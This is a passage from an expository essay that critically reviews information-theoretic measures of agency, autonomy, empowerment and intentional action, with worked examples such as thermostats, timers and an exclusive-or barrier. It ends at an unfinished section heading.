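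If the system controls its environment, conditioning on the environment removes too much. Suppose the timer switches a lamp in a dark cellar, and the environment is the level of light. The light reveals the lamp's setting, so knowing the setting adds nothing, and A_0 is 0 although the timer alone decides what happens. For such cases Bertschinger and colleagues leave out the environment and use

A\* = I(S_(n+1); S_n),

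which gives the timer its full bit. But A\* is misleading for the thermostat with the window open. It equals the 0.53 bits that the thermostat's successive actions share in slowly changing weather, although the thermostat has no memory.

When a system and its environment affect each other, both formulas can give the same values for machines that work differently. Suppose someone shuts the window, and the room is then warm after every step with the heater on and cold after every step with it off. The thermostat now switches the heater on and off at alternate steps, as the timer does. The two machines produce identical records, so A_0 is 0 and A\* is 1 bit for both. Bertschinger and colleagues define a "causal" version of their measure for an observer who knows how the parts interact, for example that ice on the sensor changes what the thermostat does but not what the timer does.

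Even this version has trouble with synergy, information that two variables carry jointly but neither carries alone. Suppose a button switches a lamp between on and off, and someone presses it at random half the time. As with the two switches in the corridor, an observer can tell the lamp's next state only if she knows both its previous state and whether someone pressed the button. The first three machines in the table control a heater with the window open, in slowly changing weather.

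| Machine | A_0 | A\* |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Die-thrower | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Timer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Push-button lamp | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The lamp is as autonomous as the timer by one formula and has no autonomy by the other. Bertschinger and colleagues conclude that in such cases an observer can't attribute the effect to the system or the environment alone.

In these examples, the heater's or lamp's setting is both its state and its action, so the observer can see the state from outside. For a system with a memory, the observer needs access to its internal state. Pandžić and colleagues avoid this requirement by using conditional mutual information to define endogenous action from a record of actions and events.

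### Autonomy in trained agents

Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, divide the information about the system's next state into four parts: what only the system provides, what only the environment provides, what either one provides, and what they provide only together (the synergy). A_0 is the sum of the first part and the synergy, and A\* is the sum of the first and third parts. Ingel and colleagues suggest that the first part alone, the system's unique information, may be the best measure of autonomy. It would be 0 for the push-button lamp. Researchers have not agreed on how to calculate the four parts, although the two methods that Ingel and colleagues tried gave similar results.

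In one experiment, an agent learned to collect food that appeared in the corners of a 5-by-5 grid. Each move carried a small penalty, and the food sometimes vanished before the agent arrived. The agent had no memory that could serve as its internal state, so the experimenters defined that state as the set of corners it was heading for, partly because this indicated the agent's intention. The choice is reasonable, but it makes the measure depend on a goal, which the measure was supposed to avoid.

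When the food rarely vanished, the best policy was to go after it every time. Once the agent had learned this policy, its unique information was 0, because the food's location determined where the agent went. Low autonomy can therefore be a sign of skill. Ingel and colleagues found that both autonomy measures fell as the agent's behaviour approached the optimum, probably because optimal behaviour leaves fewer choices.

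The other experiment used a neural network with a memory, whose contents served as its state. The network had to reproduce a repeating pattern of three symbols (2, 1, 1), but at each step the experimenters might hide the current symbol. Always answering 1 would be right two thirds of the time. When the experimenters hid more than half of the symbols, the network had to store the pattern to do better than that, and A_0 made up most of the information about its next state, compared with only a small share when they hid fewer.

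The experimenters also misreported 20% of the visible symbols. Among networks trained with most symbols hidden, those with more unique information tended to cope better with the false reports. Unique information is therefore a useful sign of whether a network relies on its memory. It isn't evidence that the network wants anything, since the timer relies completely on its memory.

### Empowerment

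Autonomy concerns what affects the system, and empowerment concerns what the system can affect. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the largest amount of information that a system's actions can carry to its later sensor readings. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, gives the formula as

empowerment = max_p(a^n) I(A^n; S_(t+n)),

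where A^n is a sequence of *n* actions and S_(t+n) is now the sensor reading that follows it. The maximum runs over all the probabilities with which the system might choose each sequence.

Suppose a robot in a grid can move up, down, left or right, and its only sensor reports its position. In open space the four moves lead to four different cells, so one move can carry log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, and the robot stays where it is if it tries either. That leaves three possible readings, so empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. To reach this maximum, the robot must make the three readings equally likely by choosing each blocked move half as often as each open one. If it chose all four moves equally often, the reading would carry only 1.5 bits. A cell beside a single wall still has an empowerment of 2 bits, because staying in place gives a fourth distinct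 reading.

Over two moves, the robot can reach nine cells from open space and six from the corner, so its empowerment rises to 3.17 and 2.58 bits, respectively. Unreliable movement lowers empowerment. If a random move replaces the robot's choice half the time, the robot makes the move it chose only 62.5% of the time, and its empowerment for one move in open space drops from 2 bits to 0.45.

An observer can calculate this from the robot's possible actions and their effects on the sensor, without knowing anything about the robot's internal state. A record of the robot's behaviour may not be enough, because the robot may never have tried some of those actions. In that case, she needs a model of the environment or the chance to make the robot try them.

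Empowerment resembles Cano Córdoba's measure of agency, which is the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities an agent could give an outcome. His measure applies to one chosen outcome, whereas empowerment covers every difference the sensor can detect. Both describe what a system could do, regardless of what it does. In the shut room, the thermostat and the die-thrower each have an empowerment of 1 bit, because each of the heater's two settings produces a different temperature. With the window open, both have 0 bits. Empowerment can therefore show that a system's actions can affect what its sensor detects, but not whether the system acts for a reason.

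*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* points out that such values depend on the environment in which they are measured, so they are not intrinsic to the agent. Kapelko instead treats empowerment as a drive and defines an agent partly by its tendency to seek situations with high empowerment. The relevant test is then whether the robot leaves the corner when it has no other reason to. This definition would exclude the die-thrower, but it also reintroduces a goal.

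*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) measures the effect of the actions a system actually takes. Agency gain is the prediction error of a model that isn't given the system's action, minus the error of an otherwise identical model that is. A positive value means that the action helps to predict what happens next. In the shut room, this measure wrongly favours the die-thrower over the thermostat. An observer who sees that the room is cold already knows that the thermostat will switch the heater on, so learning its action doesn't improve her prediction, whereas learning the die-thrower's action improves it considerably.

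### Information that a system needs to survive

Most of the information an animal has about its surroundings makes no difference to it. In 2018, Kolchinsky and Wolpert proposed counting information as semantic, or meaningful, only if a system needs it to continue existing. They define existence physically, as the system's ability to keep itself in a low-entropy state. A living bird's matter stays within a tiny fraction of its possible arrangements, and after the bird dies, its matter passes through many more.

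To measure semantic information, an observer removes the correlations between the system and its environment and compares how well the system survives with and without them. Let p(x, y) be the probability that the system is in state *x* while the environment is in state *y*. The observer replaces this distribution with p(x)p(y), which keeps the probability of each system state and each environment state the same but makes the two independent.

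Suppose a bird has hidden its food under one of four stones, two on each side of a river, and remembers which stone. Its memory carries 2 bits about the food's location. The bird flies to the side it remembers and has enough energy to look under both stones there before it starves. If the observer scrambles its memory completely, the bird goes to the wrong side half the time, and its chance of survival falls from 1 to 1/2. If she scrambles only part of the memory, so that the bird still remembers the correct side but not the correct stone, it always survives. Only 1 of the 2 bits is therefore semantic. If the bird also remembers the shape of a cloud, that information is not semantic, because scrambling it doesn't affect the bird's survival.

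A rock keeps its form without any information about its surroundings, so its semantic information is 0. An ordinary thermostat's is also 0, because it will last about as long whether or not its settings match the temperature. Since the criterion is based on what happens to the system itself, the observer doesn't have to choose a goal for it. The observer needs to know the physical states of the system and its environment, and needs a model that predicts what would happen if the correlations between them were scrambled.

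However, the measure assumes that only survival matters. A honeybee that stings a bear to defend its hive usually dies. Its information about the bear's position doesn't help it survive, so that information isn't semantic for the bee, even though the attack depends on it. The same information might count if an observer treated the whole colony as the system.

### Two-way predictability

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, object that empowerment measures influence in one direction only. They propose bi-predictability, the share of all the information in an interaction that connects what comes before an action to what comes after it:

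P = I(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)].

Here S is the information the agent uses to act, A is its action, and S′ is the state that follows.

P can never exceed 1/2. The numerator can't exceed H(S′), because the information gained about a variable can't exceed that variable's entropy. For the same reason, it can't exceed H(S) + H(A). The denominator is the sum of these two limits, so the numerator is at most half the denominator. For quantum systems, a similar quantity can reach 1.

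Hafez and colleagues add that P is lower once a system can choose its actions, but they don't prove this. The claim follows directly if S and S′ have the same entropy, as they do in any steady interaction, because the numerator is at most H(S′) and the denominator is 2H(S′) + H(A). But the same reasoning applies to any action that varies, including one that a reflex determines completely.

For a system to have agency, they require three things. Its action must not be fully determined by its state, so H(A | S) > 0. The action must affect what follows, so I(A; S′ | S) > 0. Finally, prediction must be easier in one direction than in the other. They measure this by

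ΔH = H(S′ | S, A) − H(S, A | S′),

the uncertainty about the outcome given the state and action, minus the uncertainty about the state and action given the outcome. ΔH must not be 0. The table applies these conditions to our two machines in the shut room.

| | Thermostat | Die-thrower |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Choice, H(A \| S) | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Effect, I(A; S′ \| S) | 0 bits | 1 bit |
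| Asymmetry, ΔH | 0 bits | −1 bit |

P is the same for both machines. The die-thrower meets all three conditions and the thermostat meets none, so unpredictability counts as choice under this definition. The definition also excludes a flawless chess program that always plays the same move in the same position. For language models, Hafez and colleagues base the condition of choice on random sampling of words. Many models have a setting that turns this randomness off, and a model using that setting would not be an agent by their definition.

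They tested P on a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, which follows deterministic laws and takes no actions. In two batches of 300 simulations, P averaged about 0.476 and 0.473, close to the limit, and ΔH was almost exactly 0. They say this confirms the theory, but the method would give a similar result for pure noise. In one of their descriptions, they divide each of four variables into 16 ranges, which makes 65,536 possible states, and estimate the probabilities from windows of 300 steps. In noise spread evenly over that many states, hardly any state would occur twice in a window. Each state would therefore seem to predict the next one perfectly, and P would be nearly 0.5.

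They also report that P stays high when the pendulum moves chaotically. But the exponents they use to measure chaos, which are positive for chaotic motion, are negative on average.

For programs trained to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, P was 0.33 and ΔH was −0.56. Hafez and colleagues then disturbed the runner in eight ways, for example by increasing gravity or adding noise to its sensors. An alarm based on P, ΔH and the two uncertainties that make up ΔH detected 89% of the disturbances, with a median delay of 42 time windows. An alarm based on the reward detected 44%, with a median delay of 184 windows. The first alarm is a promising way to monitor a machine, but it had four chances to react because it went off when any one of its four measures left its normal range, and the researchers do not report a false alarm rate.

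In the third test, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, held conversations with three larger ones over 4,574 turns. S was the conversation so far, A was the small model's reply and S′ was the larger model's next message. The experimenters computed P from how often each word or word fragment occurred. P changed whenever they inserted a contradiction, a new topic or an irrelevant remark. P correlated with a standard measure of text similarity in 29 of 34 conditions, but with another model's ratings of the replies in only 15. It therefore seems to measure the pattern of a conversation more than its quality.

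By definition, P requires the information the agent uses to act, which could include its internal state. But in these tests Hafez and colleagues used only sensor readings, actions and text, so an outside observer could have made the same calculations.

### Finding where the system ends

All of these measures depend on a boundary between system and environment. Bertschinger and colleagues took this boundary for granted at first, but found that it was less straightforward than it seemed. They tested their measure on gliders, which are patterns of cells that travel across the grid in a computer simulation called the Game of Life. Different cells form the glider at each step, so an observer who chose a fixed set of cells as the system would lose the glider almost immediately.

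In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) try to discover the boundaries of individuals from data. Their procedure is meant to work even for visitors to another planet who don't know what kind of life to expect, so it can't rely on membranes or genes. Some cases on Earth are hard too. An ant colony acts as a unit though most of its workers never reproduce, and a virus needs its host's machinery to complete its life cycle. They propose that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its own past into its future. Under this definition, individuality comes in degrees, and individuals can contain other individuals.

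They reinterpret the two formulas for autonomy as measures of two kinds of individuality. A\* measures organismal individuality, which is high when a system carries much of the information it needs, including information about its environment acquired by adapting. A_0 measures colonial individuality, which also counts information that exists only while the system and its environment interact. A third quantity, I(S_(n+1); E_n | S_n), measures how much the environment determines the system. In a simulation of two interacting units, organismal individuality largely disappeared and colonial individuality increased as the units' joint effect on the system's next state was strengthened.

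To find a boundary, an observer can start with a few variables and add others one at a time. If adding a variable doesn't increase the information the system carries forward, that variable doesn't belong in the system. But Krakauer and colleagues show that neither kind of individuality ever decreases as the system grows. If the observer adds a clock from another building to the thermostat, the combined system scores slightly higher than the thermostat alone, even though the two are unrelated. She can exclude the clock by also requiring that each added variable reduce the environment's influence on the system, because the clock never affected the thermostat. This requirement still doesn't tell her when to stop adding variables, since a system that includes everything has no environment to influence it. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that a precise boundary would require a penalty for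 size but don't propose one.

*How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (2017) gives a stopping rule based on integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness. A system has positive integrated information if every way of dividing it into parts would destroy some of the constraints its elements place on one another. A border lies around any set of elements whose integrated information is a local maximum. The thermostat and the distant clock would together have zero integrated information, because separating them would destroy no constraints. Applying the rule requires a causal model of every element. The researchers had one for a simulated cell cycle, but nobody has one for an animal. They present the method as a proposal that needs further validation.

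### Agency relative to a frame of reference

Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues argued in 2009 that an agent must draw its own boundary. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, summarise their three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. If another agent had to do this for it, we would have to ask what distinguished that agent, and so on forever.
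- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is itself a source of activity and doesn't only respond to its environment.
- **Normativity:** the system determines its own goals or norms.

McGregor objected in 2016 that these conditions are hard to express mathematically, and proposed that an observer use the intentional stance instead. The information measures formalise parts of the conditions. Autonomy and empowerment each cover one side of the asymmetry, and semantic information supplies a simple norm, the system's own survival. Ohmura and colleagues set aside the first condition by taking the boundary as given, and ask how an act can begin inside it.

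Abel and colleagues argue that anyone who attributes agency to a system relies on a frame of reference, a set of choices that the facts alone don't determine. One choice is where to draw the system's boundary. In their view, nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries, and no single one is correct. Whether a system is the source of its actions also depends on which variables the observer chooses, since one plausible causal model may contain an agent where another contains none. They make the same argument for each of the four properties they consider essential to agency.

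In the shut room, A_0 depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the system is the thermostat alone, A_0 is 0, because the temperature determines its next setting. If the system is the thermostat and the room together, A_0 is 1 bit, because nothing outside affects it and its present state completely determines its next one. The room is the same in both cases, and both boundaries are reasonable. An engineer repairing the thermostat would choose the first, and one heating the building might choose the second.

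Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this view makes agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system, so agency could no longer be an objective feature of anything.

The objection conflates two meanings of "objective". A passenger who walks along a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track. Her speed isn't intrinsic to her, but it isn't a matter of opinion either, because all observers who use the same frame of reference will measure the same speed. Similarly, everyone who counts only the thermostat as the system will calculate an autonomy of 0.

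Someone who knows the train's speed can convert the passenger's speed relative to the train into their speed relative to the ground, but none of the measures here comes with a general rule for converting scores between boundaries. And if the choice of frame is as arbitrary as Abel and colleagues say, a company whose software causes harm could choose a boundary that makes someone else the agent. Kagan and colleagues' objection is stronger in such a case, because a court needs a reason to prefer one boundary, and consistency within each frame doesn't provide one.

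Kagan and colleagues' own test doesn't supply that reason. They classify systems by whether experience changes how the systems process information, a change they consider necessary for agency, and they acknowledge that boundaries are fuzzy when one system operates inside another. A man who can't form new memories might write what he learns in a notebook and consult it before he acts. Experience changes how he and the notebook together respond to a question, but if the notebook is part of his environment, he responds to each page by the same rule as before.

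## Defining intentional action by five information measures

A timer can be fully autonomous, and a die-throwing machine can have as much empowerment as a thermostat, so neither autonomy nor empowerment is enough to identify intentional action. Pandžić and colleagues combine five information measures and treat an action as more or less intentional depending on how it scores on all of them. The observer needs only a record of events and actions, and doesn't have to propose a goal or look inside the system.

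Anscombe's test for intentional action was to ask "Why?", which is a request for a reason. Pandžić and colleagues ask "How?" instead, because giving a reason means referring to beliefs and goals, and they want a test that works for any kind of agent. They measure the structure of behaviour, such as how far an agent's past actions predict its next one, so their answer can't include what the agent was aiming at. In Bob's case, the measures might indicate that he started the fire intentionally, but not whether he did it for the insurance money or to destroy Alice's car.

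### Features taken from neuroscience

The neuroscientists Marcel Brass and Patrick Haggard proposed in 2008 that an intentional action has three components: what to do, when to do it and whether to do it. Zapparoli, Seghezzi and Paulesu (2017), in *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action*, explain that these components can be partly independent, both in cognition and in the brain. Pandžić and colleagues use Brass and Haggard's contrast between intentional actions and responses to a stimulus, but they don't measure the three components.

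A driver who brakes at a red light responds to one stimulus. When she chooses where to go for a walk, several options may be about equally attractive (conflict), and her choice draws on memory. No single thing she sees determines her choice (endogeny), but it depends on her surroundings as a whole (complexity). Pandžić and colleagues add cognitive control, the ability to keep to a goal despite distractions.

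Some of the neuroscience is disputed. In the experiments behind the contrast, people either follow a cue or choose a movement freely, and the pre-supplementary motor area is more active when they choose freely. Researchers often took this as evidence of a separate pathway for internally guided action. *The role of the pre-supplementary motor area in the control of action* argues that the two conditions are poorly matched, because removing the cue makes the circumstances that determine the response more complicated. Conflict between possible responses could explain the difference in activity on its own. If so, these experiments support conflict as a feature of free choice but are weak evidence that endogeny is a separate feature.

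### Conflict and control

Conflict is the uncertainty about the next action that remains once the observer knows all the current events:

H(A_(t+1) | E_t) = −Σ p(a, e) log₂ p(a | e).

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne suggested in 1957 that uncertainty could measure the conflict between competing responses. The thermostat has 0 bits of conflict and the die-thrower has 1 bit. The die-thrower's score shows why Pandžić and colleagues don't treat any single feature as sufficient.

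To measure control, the observer looks for events that made an action less likely, although the agent did it anyway. For an action *a* and an event *e*, she calculates

i(a; e) = log₂ [p(a | e) / p(a)].

This number is negative if the event lowered the probability of the action. Information theorists call such terms misinformation, because the event would have misled someone trying to predict the action. The control score is the sum of the negative terms, without the minus sign.

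Pandžić and colleagues give the example of a woman on her way to work who notices a $20 bill on the ground. Suppose she walks straight to work on 80% of all days, but on only 20% of the days when something like a bill distracts her. If she sees a bill and walks on, the term is log₂(0.2 / 0.8) = −2, so it adds 2 bits to her score.

However, someone who is never tempted gets no credit under this formula. Suppose there is a distraction on one day in five, and on the other days she walks straight to work 95% of the time. The table shows how her score changes with her resistance to distraction.

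| How often she walks past a distraction | Bits each time | Total over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.00 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 7.8 |
| 90% | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

She scores highest when she gives in most often, because her rare successes are then the most surprising. If distractions have no effect on her, she scores 0. To credit her with resisting temptation, an observer would need to know how tempting the bill was, for example from how other people reacted to it.

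A fault can also look like control. The worn thermostat responds correctly three times in four, so its probability of being off is 1/4 after a cold reading and 1/2 overall. Each time it fails to heat a cold room, it scores 1 bit for resisting the cold. The total score also grows with the length of the record and the number of sensors. If two cameras both show the $20 bill, the woman scores 4 bits for walking past it once.

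### Memory and endogeny

The memory measure is the information that an agent's past actions provide about its next one:

M = I(A_n; A_1, …, A_(n−1)).

This measure resembles Bertschinger and colleagues' A\*, but uses visible actions and the whole past. Pandžić and colleagues use it as a substitute for prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later. They consider it central because a committed agent's actions should form a connected sequence, which they regard as the most important sign of intention.

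The thermostat has no memory, but its actions form a regular sequence when the weather changes slowly. An agent can also use memory and still act irregularly. For example, a machine that switches its heater on whenever the latest temperature reading differs from the previous one has to store a reading, but if the readings are random, its actions are as irregular as coin tosses and M is 0.

Pandžić and colleagues know that regular surroundings can produce regular behaviour. They say that a habit should show a strong link between actions and preceding events, whereas a committed agent's memory score should stay high even when that link is weak. They also require endogeny, which means that no single event adds much to what the agent's last action already indicates about its next one. For every event *k*,

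I(A_(t+1); E_(t,k) | A_t) ≈ 0.

The thermostat fails this test when the weather changes one step in ten, because the temperature reading adds 0.47 bits. When the weather changes only one step in a hundred, the reading adds just 0.08 bits and memory rises from 0.53 to 0.92 bits, so the thermostat seems to be following its own plan. Only the conflict measure still shows that it is a reflex, because the current reading always determines what it does.

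### Complexity and the exclusive-or

An action could pass the endogeny test by being unrelated to the environment. Pandžić and colleagues therefore also require that events jointly predict the action, and they use synergy to measure this.

The standard example of synergy is the exclusive-or. Suppose a barrier goes up when exactly one of two lamps is lit, and each lamp is lit half the time, independently of the other. Each lamp alone provides 0 bits of information about whether the barrier is up, and both together provide 1 bit. Synergy is therefore 1 bit and conflict is 0.

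If the barrier makes the wrong move 11% of the time, at random, an observer who sees both lamps still has about 0.5 bits of uncertainty. Conflict is therefore 0.5 bits, and the lamps provide the other 0.5 bits, all of it synergy. Conflict and synergy trade off in this way because synergy is part of the total information that the events provide:

synergy ≤ I(E; A) = H(A) − H(A | E).

Moving the last term to the other side gives

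synergy + conflict ≤ H(A).

With two equally likely actions, conflict and synergy can't add up to more than 1 bit. With four, the limit is 2 bits. The definition requires relatively high conflict and very high synergy, but an agent with few options can't have much of both.

This limit applies only if the observer calculates both measures from the same events. In Pandžić and colleagues' formulas, conflict uses only the latest events, but synergy uses all events so far. The machine that compares two successive readings therefore gets 1 bit of conflict and 1 bit of synergy, although its action has an entropy of only 1 bit. The "conflict" is just the observer's ignorance of the earlier reading.

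### Measuring synergy

It is less clear how to calculate synergy for anything more complicated than an exclusive-or. Subtracting the information that each event provides alone from the information they provide together subtracts any overlap in that information twice. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, show that this can hide synergy completely. In one example, two variables carry 1 bit of synergy and also share 1 bit that either provides alone, so the subtraction gives 0.

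They propose subtracting the union of the parts instead, which counts shared information only once. To find the union, an observer considers every probability distribution that keeps the relation between each single event and the action as it was. She chooses the one in which the events together provide the least information about the action:

union = min I\*(E_1, …, E_n; A), with P\*(E_i, A) = P(E_i, A) for every *i*.

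The remaining information, the union, must come from the events individually, and the rest of the original total is synergy. In the barrier example, each lamp alone is unrelated to the barrier's movement, so she can choose a distribution in which the lamps and the barrier are all independent. The union is then 0, and the whole bit is synergy.

Pandžić and colleagues chose this measure partly because it works for any number of events. But Griffith and Koch had no general formula for the minimum, so an observer must search for it numerically. Even for a barrier that goes up only when both lamps are lit, they could show only that the synergy lies between 0.270 and 0.5 bits. Simple subtraction gives 0.189 bits, and another earlier measure gives 0.5.

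*Quantifying synergistic information using intermediate stochastic variables* (2016) still called the measurement of synergy an open question. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) pointed out a weakness of Griffith and Koch's measure: adding another target variable can raise synergy arbitrarily. The target here is the action, so a score might jump because the observer started recording the barrier's speed as well as its direction.

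The choice of events matters even more. In another of Griffith and Koch's examples, adding a third variable that alone predicts the output of the exclusive-or reduces synergy from 1 bit to 0. An observer could do the same to the barrier by adding a variable that records whether the lamps differ. The barrier would then also fail the endogeny test, because this variable alone predicts its every move. The same machine can therefore appear to act by reflex or to respond to a complex pattern, depending on how the observer describes its surroundings.

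### Scores for four machines

The table applies the five measures to the thermostat, the die-thrower, a timer that switches a heater on and off at alternate steps, and the barrier with 11% errors. The weather stays the same nine steps in ten. Whether the two lamps match also stays the same nine steps in ten, although each lamp on its own still goes on and off at random.

| Measure | Thermostat | Die-thrower | Timer | Faulty barrier |
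|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Control | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Memory | 0.53 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | At least 0.18 bits |
| Information from a single event (endogeny requires about 0) | 0.47 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Complexity | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |

The thermostat and the die-thrower both do badly overall, as they should. The timer meets three of the five conditions, although a clock would too. The timer's conflict is 1 bit because the weather provides no information about its next setting, even though its last setting fully determines the next one.

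The faulty barrier shows every feature except control to some degree, but it is only a reflex with two inputs and a loose wire. Its errors produce the conflict, and its apparent memory comes entirely from the lamps. The endogeny test was meant to detect this kind of regularity in the environment, but it misses this one because it checks events one at a time and the regularity is in their combination.

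Pandžić and colleagues define intentional action as a region in a five-dimensional space, but they don't give the region's boundaries or a way to weigh the measures against each other, so it is hard to say whether the barrier counts as acting intentionally. They treat intention as a matter of degree, as criminal courts sometimes do. But without weights, an observer can't say which of two agents acts more intentionally if one has more memory and the other more complexity.

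### Untested predictions

Pandžić and colleagues predict how four kinds of artificial agent would score on simple tasks.

| Measure | Random agent | Reflex agent | Model-free agent | Model-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Control | None | None | Some | Strong |
| Memory, endogeny and complexity | Low | Low | Medium | High |

Nobody has tested these expectations, and one of them seems inconsistent with the definition. A random agent meets the endogeny condition perfectly, because no event provides any information about its next action, but the table lists its endogeny as low. Reading the endogeny entries as values of the formula would explain "low" for the random agent but not for the reflex agent, whose actions depend heavily on single events.

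Most likely, Pandžić and colleagues have a stronger idea of endogeny in mind than their formula expresses. They describe an endogenous action as one that comes from the agent, but the formula requires only that it not come from a single event. Psychologists have faced the same problem. *Two Distinctions That Help to Chart the Interplay* quotes Schüür and Haggard's observation that, if an action is self-generated when inputs don't specify it, experiments on free selection show self-generated action in its "purest" form. By that definition, throwing a die would be an even purer case of self-generated action.

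One could repair the formula by also requiring that the agent's past actions predict its next one when the observer already knows the events. The random agent would then fail, which matches the table. But endogeny would overlap with memory, and the timer would still pass.

### The two-step task as a check

The two-step task of Daw and colleagues, in which A leads to state *a* and B to state *b* 70% of the time, can be used to check the other predictions on paper. Two simplified agents perform a version in which each state gives a reward half the time, and both look back only one trial. The model-free agent repeats its choice after a reward and switches otherwise. The model-based agent chooses A after a reward in *a* or no reward in *b*, and B otherwise, so its choice is an exclusive-or of the state and the reward.

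The following scores, which are not from the paper, use only the events of the last trial.

| Measure | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 0.88 bits | 0 bits |
| Control | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Memory | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Most information from a single event | 1 bit | 0.12 bits |
| Complexity | 0.12 bits | 1 bit |

As predicted, the model-based agent has higher endogeny and complexity. An observer who knows the model-free agent's last choice and the reward can predict its next choice exactly, but to predict the model-based agent's next choice, she also needs to know the state. The other predictions fail here. Memory and control are 0 for both agents, and conflict differs greatly between them, though Pandžić and colleagues expect it to be medium for both.

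The difference in complexity also depends on using only the last trial. If the observer includes all earlier events, as the formula for synergy does, she can eventually work out what the model-free agent chose last time. Together, the events then predict its next action almost perfectly, though no single event does, and the agent's synergy also approaches 1 bit.

High complexity would not prove that an agent plans, either. If Akam and colleagues' rule-learning agent, which doesn't plan, learned a rule for each combination of state and reward, it would behave exactly like the model-based agent here and get the same scores.

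### Does intention raise or lower entropy?

In *Towards Computational Models of Intention Detection and Intention Prediction*, Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka (2014) infer intention from how efficiently an agent moves. After each step, an observer calculates the smallest number of actions needed to get from the agent's starting state to its current one. The intention score is the proportion of steps that increase this number. An agent that heads straight for something scores 1, while one that wanders scores less because it keeps turning back towards its start.

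They tested the score on a grid version of an experiment by the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff. He showed some 18-month-old children an adult pulling apart a toy dumbbell, and showed others an adult trying and failing to do so. Children who had seen only failed attempts pulled the toy apart about as often as those who had seen the adult succeed, so they had apparently recognised what the adult was trying to do.

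| Movement | Intention score |
|---|---|
| Pulls the dumbbell apart | 1 |
| Right hand slips off | 0.92 |
| Left hand slips off | 0.83 |
| Grasps the dumbbell and holds it still | 0.83 |
| Moves at random | 0.54 |
| Does not move | 0 |

The failed attempts score well, which is an advantage over any method that looks only at results. Holding the dumbbell still also scores well, and Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka point out that children sometimes copied such movements. But the random movement scores above 0.5, so it would count as intentional by the cutoff they later used to classify people's movements in surveillance videos.

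According to Pandžić and colleagues, Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka found that intention scores were higher where entropy was lower. This finding seems to contradict the idea that intentional actions have high entropy, but the two can be formally compatible because memory, like any mutual information, is a reduction in entropy.

A woman walking steadily across a lobby has a high memory score because her next step can be predicted from her previous ones. If the observer knows nothing about the building, the events may still leave her next step uncertain, so conflict can also be high. Pandžić and colleagues also link the finding to their memory measure.

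But if the observer's record of events includes the locations of the woman and the only exit, her next step is almost certain and conflict falls to nearly 0. Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka would still give her a score near 1, which seems right because walking straight to an exit looks very intentional.

Conflict measures how unpredictable an agent's choice is, which is different from whether it had a choice. The woman could have sat down or turned round, but she had a good reason to do neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require only that an agent have an alternative, and Cano Córdoba measures how much difference its choice could make. Neither requires the agent to sometimes take the alternative. By Pandžić and colleagues' measure, however, an agent with a decisive reason has less conflict than an undecided one.

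Efficiency also doesn't cover some intentional actions, because Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka limit their account to agents that try to bring about a final state. This excludes a dancer, whose goal is the movement itself, and someone following another person at a fixed distance, whose goal is to maintain that distance.

### What the observer has to estimate

Pandžić and colleagues assume that the joint probabilities of events and actions are unknown but stationary (unchanging over time). Suppose a die-throwing machine switches a heater on nine times in ten, and halfway through the record it is replaced by one that does so one time in ten. Neither machine has any memory, but an observer who treats the record as stationary will find that successive actions share 0.32 bits of information, because an "on" suggests that the first machine is still running.

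Agents that learn or change their minds are not stationary either. Before an experimenter devalues the food, a model-free and a model-based learner may both press the lever every time, in which case all five measures are the same for both. An observer could repeatedly change the value and treat each change as an event, but this would be experimenting on the agent, not just recording its behaviour.

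The measures also need a lot of data. With three binary events at each step, ten steps can produce more than a billion different event histories. In a thousand records of a die-thrower, almost certainly no history would occur twice. Each history would therefore seem to determine the action that followed it, while no single event would seem to matter much. Without a correction for the small sample, the observer would calculate a synergy of nearly 1 bit and mistake chance for a response to a very complex pattern. She can avoid this error by looking only at the last step or two, but then she may miss a plan that takes longer.

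One-off intentions are even harder to measure. Someone who remembers to post a letter on her way home is using the kind of prospective memory that Pandžić and colleagues want to capture, but she may do it only once. To estimate any of the probabilities, an observer would have to combine this occasion with others they consider similar.

Pandžić and colleagues acknowledge some limits, including the unsolved problem of where to draw the boundary between a system and its environment. They also mention Berlyne's objection that competing responses may be only partly incompatible. A person can walk and talk at the same time, so choosing one needn't exclude the other. For now, they interpret an action in their model as one the agent selects, whether or not the agent also carries out others.

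They also acknowledge that they have not validated the measures empirically. They plan to test them in controlled artificial environments, adding distractions to measure control, and to apply them to cellular automata and evolving agents. They presented the proposal at the 2026 Artificial Life Conference. The *Publications* list of Empowering Human Intentions, the research project behind the proposal, includes no later test.

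## What behaviour alone cannot settle

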